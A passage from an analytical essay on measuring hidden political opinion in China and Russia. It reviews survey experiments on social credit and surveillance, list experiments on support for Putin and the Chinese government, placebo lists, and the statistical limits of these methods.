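Opposition to facial recognition was 23 percent in Britain and 26 percent in the United States. Kostka counted neutral respondents as "digital doubters" along with open opponents, because she thought it likely that some Chinese respondents chose "neutral" to hide their doubts. In China, 74 percent of the people who didn't support facial recognition were neutral (25 out of 34), compared with 49 percent in Germany (31 out of 63). The data can't distinguish between Chinese opponents hiding their views and Chinese opinion simply being more favourable across the board, because a general shift towards approval would also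 reduce open opposition fastest.

In China, 2 percent of respondents opposed social credit and 9 percent opposed facial recognition. Fear alone would not obviously explain this gap, since the state backs both technologies. Kostka suggests that facial recognition is more visible because people know when a camera is reading their face. The surveys took place in different years, and she warns against comparing them directly, but if she is right about visibility, opposition to social credit is low partly because people don't know what it does.

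### What happened when students learned more

Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, tested how information about China's social credit system affects public support for it. In 2019 they surveyed 750 students at three universities in the east, north and west of China and randomly divided them into four groups. One group read about the system's role in keeping order, with examples such as the punishment of a drunk driver who had caused an accident. Another read about its use for repression, such as the punishment of a citizen who had criticised the government. A third read about both, and the control group read neither.

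Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Learning about the repression lowered it by 12 percent, or about 0.9 points. Reading about drunk drivers did not raise it. The fall was larger among students who got their news only from state media, and the researchers think this is because the information shocked them more.

State media had given the students little warning. Xu and his colleagues read 646 reports on social credit from the three most important state outlets and classed 2.8 percent of them, about 18, as negative. Only one report mentioned possible political repression, in a single sentence. The drunk-driver story probably had no effect because students had heard similar stories many times.

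In a separate online survey of 2,028 Chinese internet users, people who had learned about social credit from state media supported it more. This doesn't show that state media caused the support, because people who already like the government may watch more of its news. The experiment is stronger evidence because participants were randomly assigned what to read.

Some students in the experiment probably concealed their views too, but this should have raised reported support, because students who had just read that the system punishes critics had more reason to be careful. Reported support fell instead. A more serious worry is that some students guessed what the researchers hoped to find and answered accordingly.

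Students who had read about punished critics still gave the system an average of roughly 6.6 out of 10. Ignorance of the system's political use explains part of the support, but most of that support remained after students read a short text on the subject. A week of open debate might reduce support further, or the effect of the text might fade within hours.

### The story of Xiao Zhang

A larger experiment, Guo and Kostka's *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), measured information and caution together. A market research company recruited 4,507 people in China through online panels and advertisements in apps. Each participant read a story about the daily life of a fictional character, Xiao Zhang. In some versions, Zhang discovers that the authorities are recording his payments, travel and chats, or notices that his posts keep disappearing. In others, he learns that cameras film everyone in public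 places, or that websites he used to visit have become unavailable. The control group read a version with neither surveillance nor censorship.

Respondents then said how they would feel in Zhang's place, what they would think of the situation, and what they thought of the government's real digital policies. Asking about a fictional person gives respondents some protection, so the researchers expected franker answers about Zhang than about real life.

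Positive feelings such as happiness and security fell in every group that read about surveillance or censorship. Negative feelings rose much less, and the increase was statistically significant only in three groups, all of which had read about surveillance aimed at Zhang personally. Attitudes to Zhang's fictional situation also worsened. Attitudes to real policies changed much less, and for most versions of the story the change was not statistically significant. Reading about personal surveillance lowered the attitude score for Zhang's situation more than twice as much as the score for real policies.

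Across all the groups, answers about real policies were on average 4.9 percent more positive than answers about Zhang. Guo and Kostka interpret this as moderate self-censorship, but acknowledge that people may have rationalised the real policies instead. A simpler possibility is that people honestly thought Zhang had reason to complain and they didn't, since he had found out that the authorities were reading his chats and most respondents had not found out the same about themselves.

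The 4.9 percent could therefore be too high as a measure of how many people hide their views, for the reason just given, or too low, because some respondents may have been careful about Zhang too. Guo and Kostka say that their design cannot estimate the total bias. One in three people who started the survey did not finish it. Boredom is the most likely reason, but some may have quit because they found the subject alarming.

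In 50 interviews held in ten cities before the experiment, people reacted differently to general and personal surveillance. Several barely noticed street cameras, and one said that "only criminals will mind". But people reacted intensely to monitoring of their own conversations. One was disgusted that WeChat was monitoring private chats, and another was shocked to learn that a friend's private group was being monitored too.

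Most of them presumably knew that the state watches people, but they were upset to learn, or be reminded, that it might be watching them personally. Guo and Kostka cite fieldwork by the sociologist Ariane Ollier-Malaterre, who found that Chinese citizens cope with surveillance by telling themselves they are not its targets, or by accepting it as fate. These people know the facts and are not hiding an opinion.

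### Concealed and uninformed opinion

A survey respondent who ticks 4 but thinks 2 is concealing her opinion. Another ticks 4 sincerely, but her opinion is uninformed because nobody has ever told her about a protester punished through social credit. For many purposes, it matters which kind of respondent gave the answer.

The formula for sensitivity bias, δ = π − π*, covers only the first woman. It compares expressed support (π) with private support (π*). To include the second, let πᵢ be the share who would support it if they knew what censorship has kept from them. The distance between the survey figure and informed opinion then has two parts:

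π − πᵢ = (π − π*) + (π* − πᵢ)

In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 80 tell a pollster that they support social credit. Ten of the 80 are pretending. Of the 70 who mean it, 20 would change their minds if they learned how some cities use the system against protesters. Support is 80 percent in the survey and 70 percent in private, and it would be 50 percent if people were informed.

Even a perfect indirect method would lower the figure only from 80 to 70. In a list experiment, for instance, the ten pretenders can answer truthfully because anonymity removes their reason to lie. The other 20 still count "I support the social credit system" among the statements they agree with, because they do agree with it.

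The second part of the gap is harder to estimate than the first, partly because private opinion already exists, while informed opinion depends on which facts somebody chooses to tell people. Xu and his colleagues told students about a critic who had been punished. Another researcher could tell them about fraudsters the system had caught, although the drunk-driver result suggests that this would change little. A few more facts would also change many opinions in democracies, including opinions about AI, but in China the state deliberately removes some of the facts, all from one side.

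Limits on criticism can shape what people sincerely think of AI. Some Chinese parents told the *New York Times* that they were comfortable with AI toys because they believed the government would not let the models produce anything harmful. These parents probably meant it, and might give AI the highest trust score even on an anonymous survey. But they have also lived with a press and an internet from which posts about self-driving crashes tend to disappear.

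Secrecy can make survey answers look more sincere, because people can't hide an objection to something they don't know about. If a government hides its surveillance well, fewer people object to it, so fewer have an objection to hide, and the gap between direct and indirect estimates shrinks. A small gap is therefore good evidence that people mean what they say, but poor evidence that they would say the same after an open debate.

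Guo and Kostka recommend that future studies use indirect methods such as list experiments. For AI, the most useful design would combine a list experiment with the approach of Xu and his colleagues. Researchers would give a random half of respondents information that censors have removed, then run the list experiment on everyone. Among respondents who weren't given the information, the difference between the direct and list estimates would show how much people conceal. The difference between the two halves' list estimates would show how much of their support depends on not knowing the censored information.

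## List experiments on support for Putin in Russia, 2015 to 2022

Researchers have run list experiments in Russia several times to estimate how many people privately support Vladimir Putin. In 2015 the method seemed to work well. In 2020 the same team found far less support for Putin than people expressed openly, but the same was true for Fidel Castro, and few Russians have a reason to lie about Castro. List experiments on Chinese opinion about AI could be just as hard to interpret.

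### Counting politicians on a card

In January 2015 interviewers from the Levada Center, a well-regarded Russian pollster, showed a list of politicians to a national sample of about 1,600 people. A random half saw Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, the leaders of opposition parties the Kremlin tolerated. The other half saw those three and Putin. Respondents circled a number on a card to show how many of the politicians they supported, and were not asked which ones (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2015).

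In a list experiment reported in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023), people shown the names of three party leaders supported 1.11 of them on average, and people shown the same three names plus Putin's supported 1.92. The lists were assigned at random, so both groups should support the three party leaders about equally, and the extra 0.81 must come from Putin. This means that 81 percent of people support him, compared with the 86 percent who said they did when interviewers asked directly.

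The same reasoning in symbols starts with person i, who supports Yᵢ of the three party leaders. Let Dᵢ be 1 if that person privately supports Putin and 0 if not. With the short list the honest count is Yᵢ, and with the long list it is Yᵢ + Dᵢ. Subtracting one average from the other removes Y and leaves the average of D, which is the private support π* from the formula for sensitivity bias:

estimate of π* = (mean count with Putin) − (mean count without Putin) = 1.92 − 1.11 = 0.81

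The count protects the respondent because different sets of opinions can produce the same number. Someone who circles 2 on a list of four could have any of six pairs in mind, and three of those pairs include Putin.

Blair and colleagues describe two assumptions the calculation needs besides the random split. "No design effects" means that adding Putin's name to the list doesn't change how many of the other three names a person counts. "No liars" means that people who see his name count him if and only if they support him.

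Respondents have the most reason to lie when their true count is at either end of the scale. A person who supports none of the four politicians can answer truthfully only by circling 0, which tells anyone who reads the card that she doesn't support Putin. Survey researchers call this a floor effect. When the risky answer is "yes", as in a question about drug use, the problem is a ceiling effect, because a person to whom every item applies reveals her drug use by reporting the maximum.

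Frye and colleagues calculated how much a floor effect could have inflated their estimate of Putin's support. In January 2015, 37 percent of the people who saw Putin listed with the party leaders circled 1. If all of them actually supported nobody and circled 1 out of fear, support for Putin would be 44 percent instead of 81. The team thought this implausible, since it would mean that no one in the group supported only Putin. When asked directly, 27 percent said that they supported Putin and none of the three party leaders. This evidence is not quite conclusive, because a frightened person who supported no politician would have said the same.

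### Why a list estimate is so imprecise

In January 2015, the 95 percent confidence interval for support for Putin was 85 to 88 percent using the direct question. With the same number of respondents, the list experiment gave an interval of 70 to 91 percent, or about ten points either way.

Blair and colleagues give the variance of a list estimate when half of N respondents see the long list:

variance = [π*(1 − π*) + 4·var(Y) + 4·cov(Y, D)] / (N − 1)

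The term π*(1 − π*) is the variance of answers to a yes-or-no question. The variance of Y measures how much people differ in the number of harmless items they count, and the covariance measures whether people who hold the sensitive opinion count more of those items than others do. In the studies that Blair and colleagues collected, var(Y) averaged 0.75 and cov(Y, D) averaged 0.025. With 2,000 respondents and half of them holding the opinion, the part in brackets is 0.25 + 3 + 0.1 = 3.35, which gives a standard error of 4.09 points. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the harmless items. A direct question to 2,000 people has a standard error of 1.10 points, and a list experiment would need about 28,000 people to match it.

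Comparing a list experiment with a direct question will often fail to detect a sensitivity bias of ten points, even with 2,000 respondents. The five-point gap in January 2015 was not statistically significant, but a survey of that size could easily have failed to detect a larger bias.

A list experiment can also be less accurate overall than a direct question that some people answer dishonestly. According to *Errata*, a set of corrections to the paper by Blair and colleagues, the list estimate is more accurate only when dishonest answers bias the direct estimate by more than 5.6 points with 1,000 respondents, or 3.9 points with 2,000.

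### The gap grows

In 2015 the team also tried a list with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin in place of the party leaders, and repeated both versions in March. All four estimates of Putin's support fell between 79 and 81 percent. The researchers concluded that most of the support was genuine, and others often cited the study as proof that Russian polls were reliable.

By late 2020 Putin's approval had dropped, and Russians had more reason to be careful about criticizing him. Russian security services had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny that August, and the authorities arrested him when he came home in January 2021. The team hired the Levada Center for four more surveys in 2020 and 2021, and another in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The table shows the results for Putin, with a separate figure for each version of the list.

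| Survey | Direct question (%) | List estimates (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | 86 | 81, 79 | 5, 7 |
| March 2015 | 88 | 80, 79 | 8, 9 |
| November 2020 | 63 | 54, 50 | 9, 13 |
| February 2021 | 63 | 40 | 23 |
| March 2021 | 63 | 40, 44 | 23, 19 |
| June 2021 | 69 | 46, 48 | 23, 21 |
| June 2022 | 84 | 63, 55 | 21, 29 |

Taken literally, the March 2021 figures mean that fewer than half of Russians supported Putin and that about a third of those who said they did were pretending.

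Sampling error can't explain the change since 2015. In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an international network of scholars, the team published a confidence interval for each gap. In 2015 every interval included or touched zero, while in 2021 every interval for Putin was at least 9 points from zero. In most waves they also ran a double list experiment, in which everyone answers two lists, only one of which includes Putin. This roughly halves the variance. On that measure the gap was 12 points wider in March 2021 than in March 2015, a statistically significant difference.

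### Castro, Brezhnev and an entrepreneur

A wider gap could mean more people were hiding their views, or the lists were undercounting for some other reason. To tell these apart, the team used placebo lists, which replaced the sensitive item with a harmless one.

In March 2015 the researchers tested a politically safe name, Fidel Castro, on a list with Alexander Lukashenko, Angela Merkel and Nelson Mandela. Asked directly, 60 percent of respondents said they supported Castro, but the list experiment put his support at 51 percent. Since hardly anyone in Russia would feel obliged to praise Castro, the researchers took the nine-point gap as evidence of artificial deflation, respondents' tendency to undercount when a list is longer.

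Suppose that careless counting lowers the average count by p for each name on a list. The average is then 3p too low for a three-name list and 4p too low for a four-name list, so the difference between them, which is the estimated support for the fourth name, is too low by p. The bias is the same for lists of any length. In the 2015 data, respondents who saw only Lukashenko, Merkel and Mandela reported supporting an average of 1.32 of them when interviewers asked about each separately, but 1.14 when they counted them on a list. That is a loss of 6 points per name, not far from the 9 points for Castro.

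The researchers suggested that including Putin might make the other politicians look weak by comparison, so that a person who would have counted Mironov on the short list leaves him out on the long one. This could lower the estimate of Putin's support.

Another placebo asked how many of the descriptions "male", "female", "married" and "over 55" applied to the respondent. The list and the direct questions both put the share of people over 55 at about 28 percent. People evidently find it easier to count facts about themselves than politicians they support, and counting opinions about AI is more like counting politicians.

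The later placebo lists produced much larger gaps.

| Harmless figure | Direct question (%) | List estimate (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, March 2015 | 60 | 51 | 9 |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56 | 34 | 22 |
| Leonid Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61 | 39 | 22 |
| Pavel Grudinin, June 2021 | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Castro, June 2022, with other leaders | 54 | 40 | 14 |
| Castro, June 2022, with statements | 54 | 23 | 31 |

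Brezhnev led the Soviet Union until 1982, and Grudinin is an entrepreneur who ran for president as the Communist Party's candidate. The list estimate of support for Grudinin was 12 points lower than the direct one. If support for him was sensitive at all, people should have been reluctant to admit it, which would have made the list estimate higher.

In June 2022 the team also tested whether using lists of politicians caused the deflation. It replaced the other names with statements such as "I am satisfied with my income level" and added "I support the activities of Vladimir Putin". Deflation got worse for both Putin and Castro.

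### What is left for concealment

If Castro's gap measures only artificial deflation, subtracting it from Putin's gap should leave the part caused by people hiding their views. In June 2022, when the list contained other leaders, the gap was 21 points for Putin and 14 for Castro, a difference of 7. When the list contained statements, the gap was 29 for Putin and 31 for Castro, a difference of minus 2. The average difference is 2 or 3 points.

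The uncertainty is larger than the result. Each gap has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, and subtracting one gap from another makes the margin larger. If the errors are independent, the remainder is 7 points give or take 12 for the lists of leaders, and minus 2 give or take 13 for the lists of statements. Independence is only roughly true, because the same people answered all the questions. The average could be anywhere from about minus 7 to 12. The data are therefore consistent with nobody hiding their views, and also with about one Russian in ten claiming to support Putin without meaning it. They give little support to a figure of 20 or 30 percent.

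Repeating the subtraction for 2021 gives a similar answer if the placebo is Castro or Brezhnev, whose 22-point gaps are close to Putin's. If the placebo is Grudinin, about ten points of Putin's gap remain.

Subtraction assumes, however, that every figure loses the same number of points. In 2021 the losses looked more like a constant fraction, since Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin each lost between 36 and 40 percent of the supporters they had in direct questions. If so, a figure as popular as Putin would lose more points than Castro, and subtracting Castro's gap would overstate how many people conceal their views of Putin. *Artificial Inflation or Deflation* reports a similar pattern in household surveys in Uruguay and Honduras. List experiments gave very low estimates for common behaviours and, according to the study, could exaggerate how many people lie about popular, socially approved things.

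On the June 2022 list with other leaders, estimated support for Castro was 40 percent, or 0.74 of the 54 percent who supported him openly. Dividing the list's 63 percent estimate for Putin by 0.74 gives 85 percent, close to the 84 percent who supported him openly. But the same correction for the list with statements gives 129 percent, so the undercount can't be a constant fraction either. Nobody has a rule that predicts how much a given list will undercount.

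### The Navalny test

Support for Navalny was risky to admit in early 2021. If list experiments bring out hidden opinions, they should have found more support for him than direct questions did, but they found little or no extra support. In February 2021, 20 percent of respondents said openly that they supported him, and two lists gave estimates of 21 and 15 percent. In March, the figures were 22 percent from the direct question and 23 percent from the list.

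Frye and colleagues compare what would have to be true if the lists were accurate and if they were not. If they were accurate, Putin was much less popular than the polls showed. But Russians must then also have been hiding a dislike of Castro, Brezhnev and Grudinin, in some cases about as often as they hid a dislike of Putin, and must have become much more secretive about Castro since 2015. Yet they must have felt free to tell an interviewer that they supported a man who had just been jailed for opposing the government. It is hard to believe that all of this is true.

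The other reading is that the lists undercounted everyone. In that case, Putin was about as popular as direct questions suggested, and Navalny was much more popular, because undercounting hid supporters that the list should have revealed. If the lists missed 38 percent of Navalny's supporters, as they did on average for the placebo figures, his true support was between 24 and 37 percent. This reading assumes only that support for the three placebo figures isn't sensitive. The researchers prefer it, though they don't rule out some concealment about Putin.

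That assumption is reasonable but may not hold. Cuba is friendly to Moscow, and a respondent who wanted to seem loyal might also claim to support Castro and Brezhnev. Open support for Stalin rose from 45 to 60 percent between March 2015 and March 2021, perhaps because opinions changed or because people took more care to sound patriotic. Grudinin is a better placebo in this respect, and his smaller gap leaves the most room for concealment.

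A different kind of error could explain Navalny's result without hidden supporters. If some respondents circle a number at random, they average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, so their estimated support for the extra person is 50 percent, whoever it is. This pulls every estimate towards 50 percent, which would raise Navalny's figure and lower Putin's. But it would also have raised Grudinin's, which fell from 30 to 18 percent.

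No one knows why deflation grew so much after 2015. The Levada Center had switched from paper to tablets and had taken over random assignment from the researchers, who found no sign that it had made mistakes. If something as minor as the switch to tablets caused the increase, a placebo list from an earlier survey is a poor guide to deflation in a later one, and researchers need a new placebo list for each survey.

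This doubt also applies to Blair and colleagues' estimate that people overstate their support for authoritarian regimes by 14.2 points on average. Fourteen of the 21 estimates in that average come from Russia. The other seven come from China, where the list experiments have the same weakness if they lack placebos. Some of the 14.2 points may therefore come from artificial deflation.

The team was more confident about change over time. Between June 2021 and June 2022, open support for Putin rose by 15 points, and list estimates rose as well. If undercounting was about as severe in both years, Putin did become more popular after the invasion.

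Even a well-designed list experiment can't measure the views of people who refuse to be interviewed. In June 2021, 54 percent of the people interviewers approached agreed to take part, compared with 43 percent in June 2022. If opponents of the war were more likely to refuse, both the direct question and the list experiment would overstate support for Putin.

### Support for the war

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, ran a list experiment on support for the war itself on 4 April 2022. They recruited 3,000 people on Toloka, a Russian website where people do small tasks for pay. The harmless items were monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. The sensitive item was "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine".

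Sixty-eight percent said openly that they supported those actions, but the list experiment put support at only 53 percent. The sample was younger, more urban and better educated than the country's population. Weighting by sex, age and education changed the figures to 71 and 61 percent, a gap of ten points. A later version of the study, using different data, also found a gap of about ten points.

Chapkovski and Schaub reported no placebo list, so it is unclear how much of the gap is concealment. Undercounting like that in the Levada Center's face-to-face surveys could have caused the whole gap, but people surveyed online may respond differently. Frye and colleagues note that in another study with online samples, a list of politicians overstated support for Putin instead.

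Comparing cautious people with risk-takers gives better evidence of concealment. Among respondents who said they generally avoided risks, 66 percent supported the war when asked directly, but the list experiment put their support at 46 percent. Among those willing to take risks, the two figures were nearly the same. Risk aversion had almost no connection with age or education in this sample, and there is no obvious reason why cautious people would count list items less accurately. But dividing a sample makes an imprecise method even less precise. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 3,000 respondents, two groups must differ by at least 18 points before a list experiment can reliably tell them apart.

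Fear of the state may not be the only reason people overstate their support. In another experiment, Chapkovski and Schaub found that 87 percent of people who got most of their news from television said they supported the war when asked directly, but the list method showed about the same support among them as among everyone else. The researchers think these viewers were partly conforming to what they took to be the accepted opinion.

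### How apparent popularity affects support

People may also sincerely adopt an opinion because they believe that others hold it. Buckley, Marquardt and colleagues tested this in four Russian surveys between November 2020 and September 2021 (*Endogenous Popularity*, 2023). Some respondents read that about 67 percent of Russians supported Putin and that this was a strong and stable majority. Others read that only about 67 percent supported him and that his rating was lower than in recent years. A control group read neither text. All three groups then said whether they supported him.

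The unfavourable description lowered support by 6 to 11 points, and the favourable one had no significant effect. Buckley and colleagues suggest that the favourable description told people nothing new. But they also cite a December 2021 survey in which only about 42 percent of Russians thought that most citizens supported the president, so the description should have been news to many of the others. People may instead pay more attention to bad news, which the researchers also consider possible.

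To test whether the change was sincere, the team added a list experiment to the largest of the four surveys, which was online and had more than 16,000 respondents. Open support fell by 11 points and the list estimate by 12. If the unfavourable description had only made people more willing to admit a dislike they already felt, the list estimate would have stayed the same. Undercounting should have little effect on these differences, because it should affect every group about equally and cancel out when one group is subtracted from another.

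In August 2021, the direct question and the list gave the same figure in the control group, 56 percent. Two months earlier, the Levada Center's lists had found gaps of more than 20 points. The match is weaker evidence that respondents answered candidly than it appears, because Buckley and colleagues had first removed those whose list counts contradicted their direct answers, which tends to bring the two estimates together.

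The experiment shows that a government can gain sincere support by keeping unfavourable polls out of the news. If the same is true of AI, Chinese respondents who never see unfavourable polls about it may think better of it than they otherwise would.

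## List experiments on support for the Chinese Communist Party

About nine in ten people in China tell pollsters that they trust or support the central government. Political scientists have been checking that figure with list experiments since 2012, and have found support to be between 4 and nearly 30 points lower than when people are asked directly. The smallest gap would mean the polls are roughly accurate, while the largest would mean that almost a third of the people who say they support the government do not actually support it. If Chinese respondents undercount items on long lists, as Russians did in 2021, some of the larger gaps may have little to do with fear.

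### From 4 points to 28

Wenfang Tang, a political scientist, included a list experiment in the Chinese part of the 2012–13 World Values Survey, which interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang 2022) reports Tang's results as 92 percent trust in the central government when people were asked directly and 88 percent by list, a gap of 4 points. Tang's own article in American Affairs, *The “Surprise” of Authoritarian Resilience in China*, puts the share of people who hide their unhappiness with the central government higher, at 8 to 10 percent. It describes the idea that Chinese respondents lie out of fear as somewhat out of date.

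Later online studies found much more concealment. For *The Faces of China's Online Labor Markets*, Li, Shi and Zhu recruited 1,419 adults in the summer of 2016 through Zhubajie, a website where people do design and service jobs for pay. When asked directly, 10 percent said they distrusted central government leaders, but the list estimate was 38 percent. Robinson and Tannenberg (2018), in *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, ran four lists in one web survey, each on a standard question about support for the regime, and found gaps of 16 to 22 points between the direct and list estimates. Nicholson and Huang cite a gap of 25 points from the version published a year later.

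Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people from an online panel between April and June 2018. The control group reported how many of four groups they trusted: neighbors, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users, and the police. Other respondents saw the same list plus either the central government or their city or county government. A separate list tested support for the decision by China's legislature that March to remove presidential term limits. Its harmless items were bike sharing, smoking, restrictions on celebrating Western holidays, and sending children to study abroad.

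A team at the University of Southern California (USC) found the largest gaps between direct answers and list estimates. It surveyed about 2,000 people online in June 2020 and another 2,000 that November, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. The sensitive statements on its lists included "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". About 95 percent of respondents said they supported Xi when asked directly, but the list estimates were 65 to 70 percent.

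| Survey | Opinion | Direct (%) | List (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey, 2012–13 | Trusts central government | 92 | 88 | 4 |
| Zhubajie workers, 2016 | Does not distrust central leaders | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| Online panel, 2018 | Trusts central government | 90 | 77 | 14 |
| Online panel, 2018 | Trusts local government | 72 | 67 | 5 |
| Online panel, 2018 | Supports removing the term limit | 60 | 37 | 23 |
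| USC surveys, 2020 | Supports Xi Jinping | about 95 | 65–70 | 25–30 |
| USC surveys, 2020 | Government works for the people | 90–94 | about 65 | 25–29 |
| USC surveys, 2020 | China's system of government is best | 85–89 | just over 50 | about 35 |

The USC team's article puts the average overstatement of support at 28.5 points near the beginning and 25.5 at the end. USC Dornsife, the college where the researchers work, described the overstatement as "up to" 28.5 points, which can't be right either, because the gap on China's system of government was about 35. These discrepancies don't change the overall picture, but anyone quoting the study should say which number they mean.

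The anthropologist Jason Hickel, in *Support for government in China*, draws the opposite lesson from most of the same estimates. He argues that the list experiments still show support of 62 to 77 percent, far above the 33 percent of Americans or 39 percent of Danes who say they trust their governments. That is a fair point about trust in the central government and support for Xi. But his range omits the two lowest estimates, just over 50 percent for the system of government and 37 percent for removing the term limit. The confidence interval for the term limit estimate includes 50 percent, so Nicholson and Huang conclude only that they found no evidence of majority support.

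### Why the estimates differ

Tang's was the only one of these surveys to use in-person interviews, and it found the smallest gap between the list and direct estimates. This may be because a list hides people's answers less well in person. The USC team notes that people sometimes count the items on their fingers, which shows the interviewer which ones they agree with. People who noticed this would have a reason to keep hiding their views, so the list estimate would stay close to the direct one. But the household surveys described below also used in-person interviews, and their list estimate of trust in county officials was 14 points lower than the direct one.

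The USC team also criticizes Tang's harmless items. If the authorities can check an item, such as whether someone attends a sports match every week, they can work back from the total to the sensitive answer. The team therefore preferred vague statements like "I consider myself a sports fan". This is sensible, but it may not explain much here. Nicholson and Huang say they borrowed some of their items from Tang, and nobody can check whether a respondent trusts the neighbors.

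Who was in the sample matters too. The Zhubajie workers were younger, more urban and better educated than the population, and they trusted the government less than respondents in national surveys did. Li, Shi and Zhu found the same difference between internet users and everyone else within those national surveys. A sample with more people who distrust the government has more people with something to hide. This can't be the whole explanation, however, because the USC sample came much closer to the census and its gaps were about as large. (It still missed many older people. In November, 1.6 percent of respondents were aged 65 to 75, compared with 10 percent in the census.)

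The subject of the question seems to matter most. Nicholson and Huang asked the same people about three subjects in one survey and got gaps of 5, 14 and 23 points. Those gaps cover most of the range between Tang's result and that of Li, Shi and Zhu, with no change of mode, sample or year. Nicholson and Huang conclude that people both trust and fear the central government more than the local one, and that the term limit was the most sensitive of the three subjects.

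In the USC surveys, the gap between support stated directly and support estimated from lists did not shrink as questions moved away from Xi, so we can't assume it would be small for questions about technology. It was about as large for "the government works for the people" as for Xi, and larger still for the system of government. The team suspects that some people were too nervous to leave Xi off even an anonymous list, which would make the true gap for Xi wider than the measured one. People may also like Xi more than the system.

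Some of the gap may come from the different ways the questions let people answer. The USC team offered seven answers to the direct question, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and counted "somewhat agree" as support. On a list, people can only count a statement or leave it out. Someone lukewarm about the system might choose "somewhat agree" when asked directly but leave the statement out when counting, without hiding anything.

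Nicholson and Huang suggest that trust fell and the subject became more sensitive between Tang's survey and theirs. This is plausible, since China became more repressive over those years, but the gaps don't rise steadily. For central leaders or the central government, they were 4 points in 2012–13, 28 in 2016, 14 in 2018 and 25 to 30 in 2020.

Chance could account for some of this variation. If the lists were about as noisy as the average one in Blair and colleagues' collection, the 28-point gap among the Zhubajie workers has a margin of error of about 10 points, and Nicholson and Huang's 14-point gap has one of about 11. The two gaps differ by 14 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so the true gap could just about be the same in both surveys. Nicholson and Huang's 5-point gap for local government is even weaker evidence, because the confidence interval for their list estimate of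 67 percent extends below 50, which means a margin of at least 17 points.

### No placebo lists

None of the accounts of these experiments describes a placebo list, so nobody knows whether Chinese respondents undercount as much as Russians did in 2021. If they did, subtracting the 22 points that Castro and Brezhnev lost to undercounting would leave 3 to 8 points of the gap the USC team found for Xi, and subtracting Grudinin's 12 would leave 13 to 18. If undercounting instead removes a fixed share of supporters, the Russian losses of 36 to 40 percent would reduce 95 percent support for Xi to between 57 and 61 percent. That is below the USC team's list estimate, so undercounting would more than account for the gap.

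The USC team says that concealment in China is nearly three times as great as in Russia, using the 7-point Russian gap from 2015. The Russian gaps in 2021 were 19 to 23 points, not much smaller than the Chinese ones, and Frye and colleagues attribute most of them to undercounting.

Two Chinese lists give better reason to think that some of the Chinese gap is real, because they produced higher estimates than direct questions did, and undercounting can only lower an estimate. Among the Zhubajie workers, 32 percent admitted directly that they had bribed an official, while the list estimate was 47 percent. In the USC surveys, 8 percent of the people who wouldn't join a protest against the government said directly that fear was the reason, while the list suggested that nearly 40 percent of all respondents stayed away out of fear. In Russia, by contrast, the lists found hardly any hidden supporters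 of Navalny.

Random answers could also pull an estimate towards 50 percent, but about 83 percent of respondents would have to answer at random to move the bribery figure from 32 to 47 percent, and 70 percent would have to do so to cut trust in central leaders from 90 to 62 percent. The USC team also reports that its results hardly changed when it left out inattentive respondents.

The protest result has a different weakness. The direct question made people choose between fear of the consequences and support for the government's policies as their reason for staying at home. Someone who felt both might well choose support, but could still count the statement about fear on the list, where the two were not alternatives. This may explain some of the rise from 8 to 40 percent, so the bribery list is probably better evidence that Chinese respondents reveal things in list experiments that they won't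 say openly.

Nicholson and Huang's list for local government can serve as a rough placebo, because it used the same harmless items and the same survey as the list for the central government, and criticizing local officials is much safer. If undercounting lowers every estimate by the same number of points, it lowered the local one by at most the 5-point gap, unless people understate their trust in local government. Concealment would then account for at least 8 of the 14 points for the central government. This is only suggestive, since the local figure could be off by 17 points or more. A list with a popular, politically harmless name would be a much better test and would add very little to the cost of a survey.

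Li, Lü and colleagues (2026), in *The shadow of social desirability bias*, cite the Russian study in a footnote and accept that list experiments can exaggerate concealment. They say that such errors matter most to researchers who compare levels of trust across surveys, and less to those who study what makes trust rise or fall.

### What concealment does to comparisons

Much research on public opinion compares groups, for example by testing whether people with pensions trust officials more than people without them. Blair and colleagues point out that concealment distorts such a comparison only if the bias it causes differs between the groups.

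Suppose 100 villagers receive a new state pension and 100 similar villagers do not, and half of each group privately trusts county officials. Of the 50 recipients who distrust officials, 20 claim otherwise for fear of losing their pensions. Only 5 of the 50 distrustful villagers without pensions also claim to trust officials. The survey then shows 70 percent trust among recipients and 55 percent among the others, and a researcher reports that pensions raise trust by 15 points, even though they had no effect on it.

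The error can also hide a real effect. If pensions had raised private trust to 60 percent and everyone who received one answered honestly, the survey would show 60 percent trust in that group. If 10 of the 50 distrustful villagers without pensions pretended to trust, the survey would show 60 percent in the group without pensions too, and the researcher would conclude that pensions had no effect on trust.

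Li, Lü and colleagues looked for this problem in real data. The 2015 China Household Finance Survey included a list experiment that added "county or district officials" to a list of doctors, scientists, teachers and lawyers. The 2014 China Family Panel Studies asked people directly to rate their trust in such officials from 0 to 10. Both were large national surveys with face-to-face interviews. The researchers kept only the 74 prefectures (areas one level below a province) that appeared in both, which left 12,156 people in the first survey and 14,368 in the second.

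The list experiment estimated that 23.4 percent of respondents trusted the officials, with a confidence interval of 18.4 to 28.4. The direct question put trust at 37.8 percent, and at 35.6 percent two years later. The researchers counted a direct rating of 6 or more as trust, and a cutoff of 7 would have lowered the direct figure and narrowed the gap. The two surveys also questioned different people in different years. For both reasons, the 14-point gap is a weaker result than those from surveys that asked the same respondents both ways.

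The comparisons between groups are the main result. In the direct data, people with health insurance, pension insurance or the rural pension trusted county officials more than people without them, and the differences were statistically significant. Scholars have used this common finding to argue that the Party wins support by looking after people. In the list data, the estimated differences were close to zero for both kinds of pension, and slightly negative but not significant for health insurance. There was a similar discrepancy for household income, with richer people trusting local officials less in the list data.

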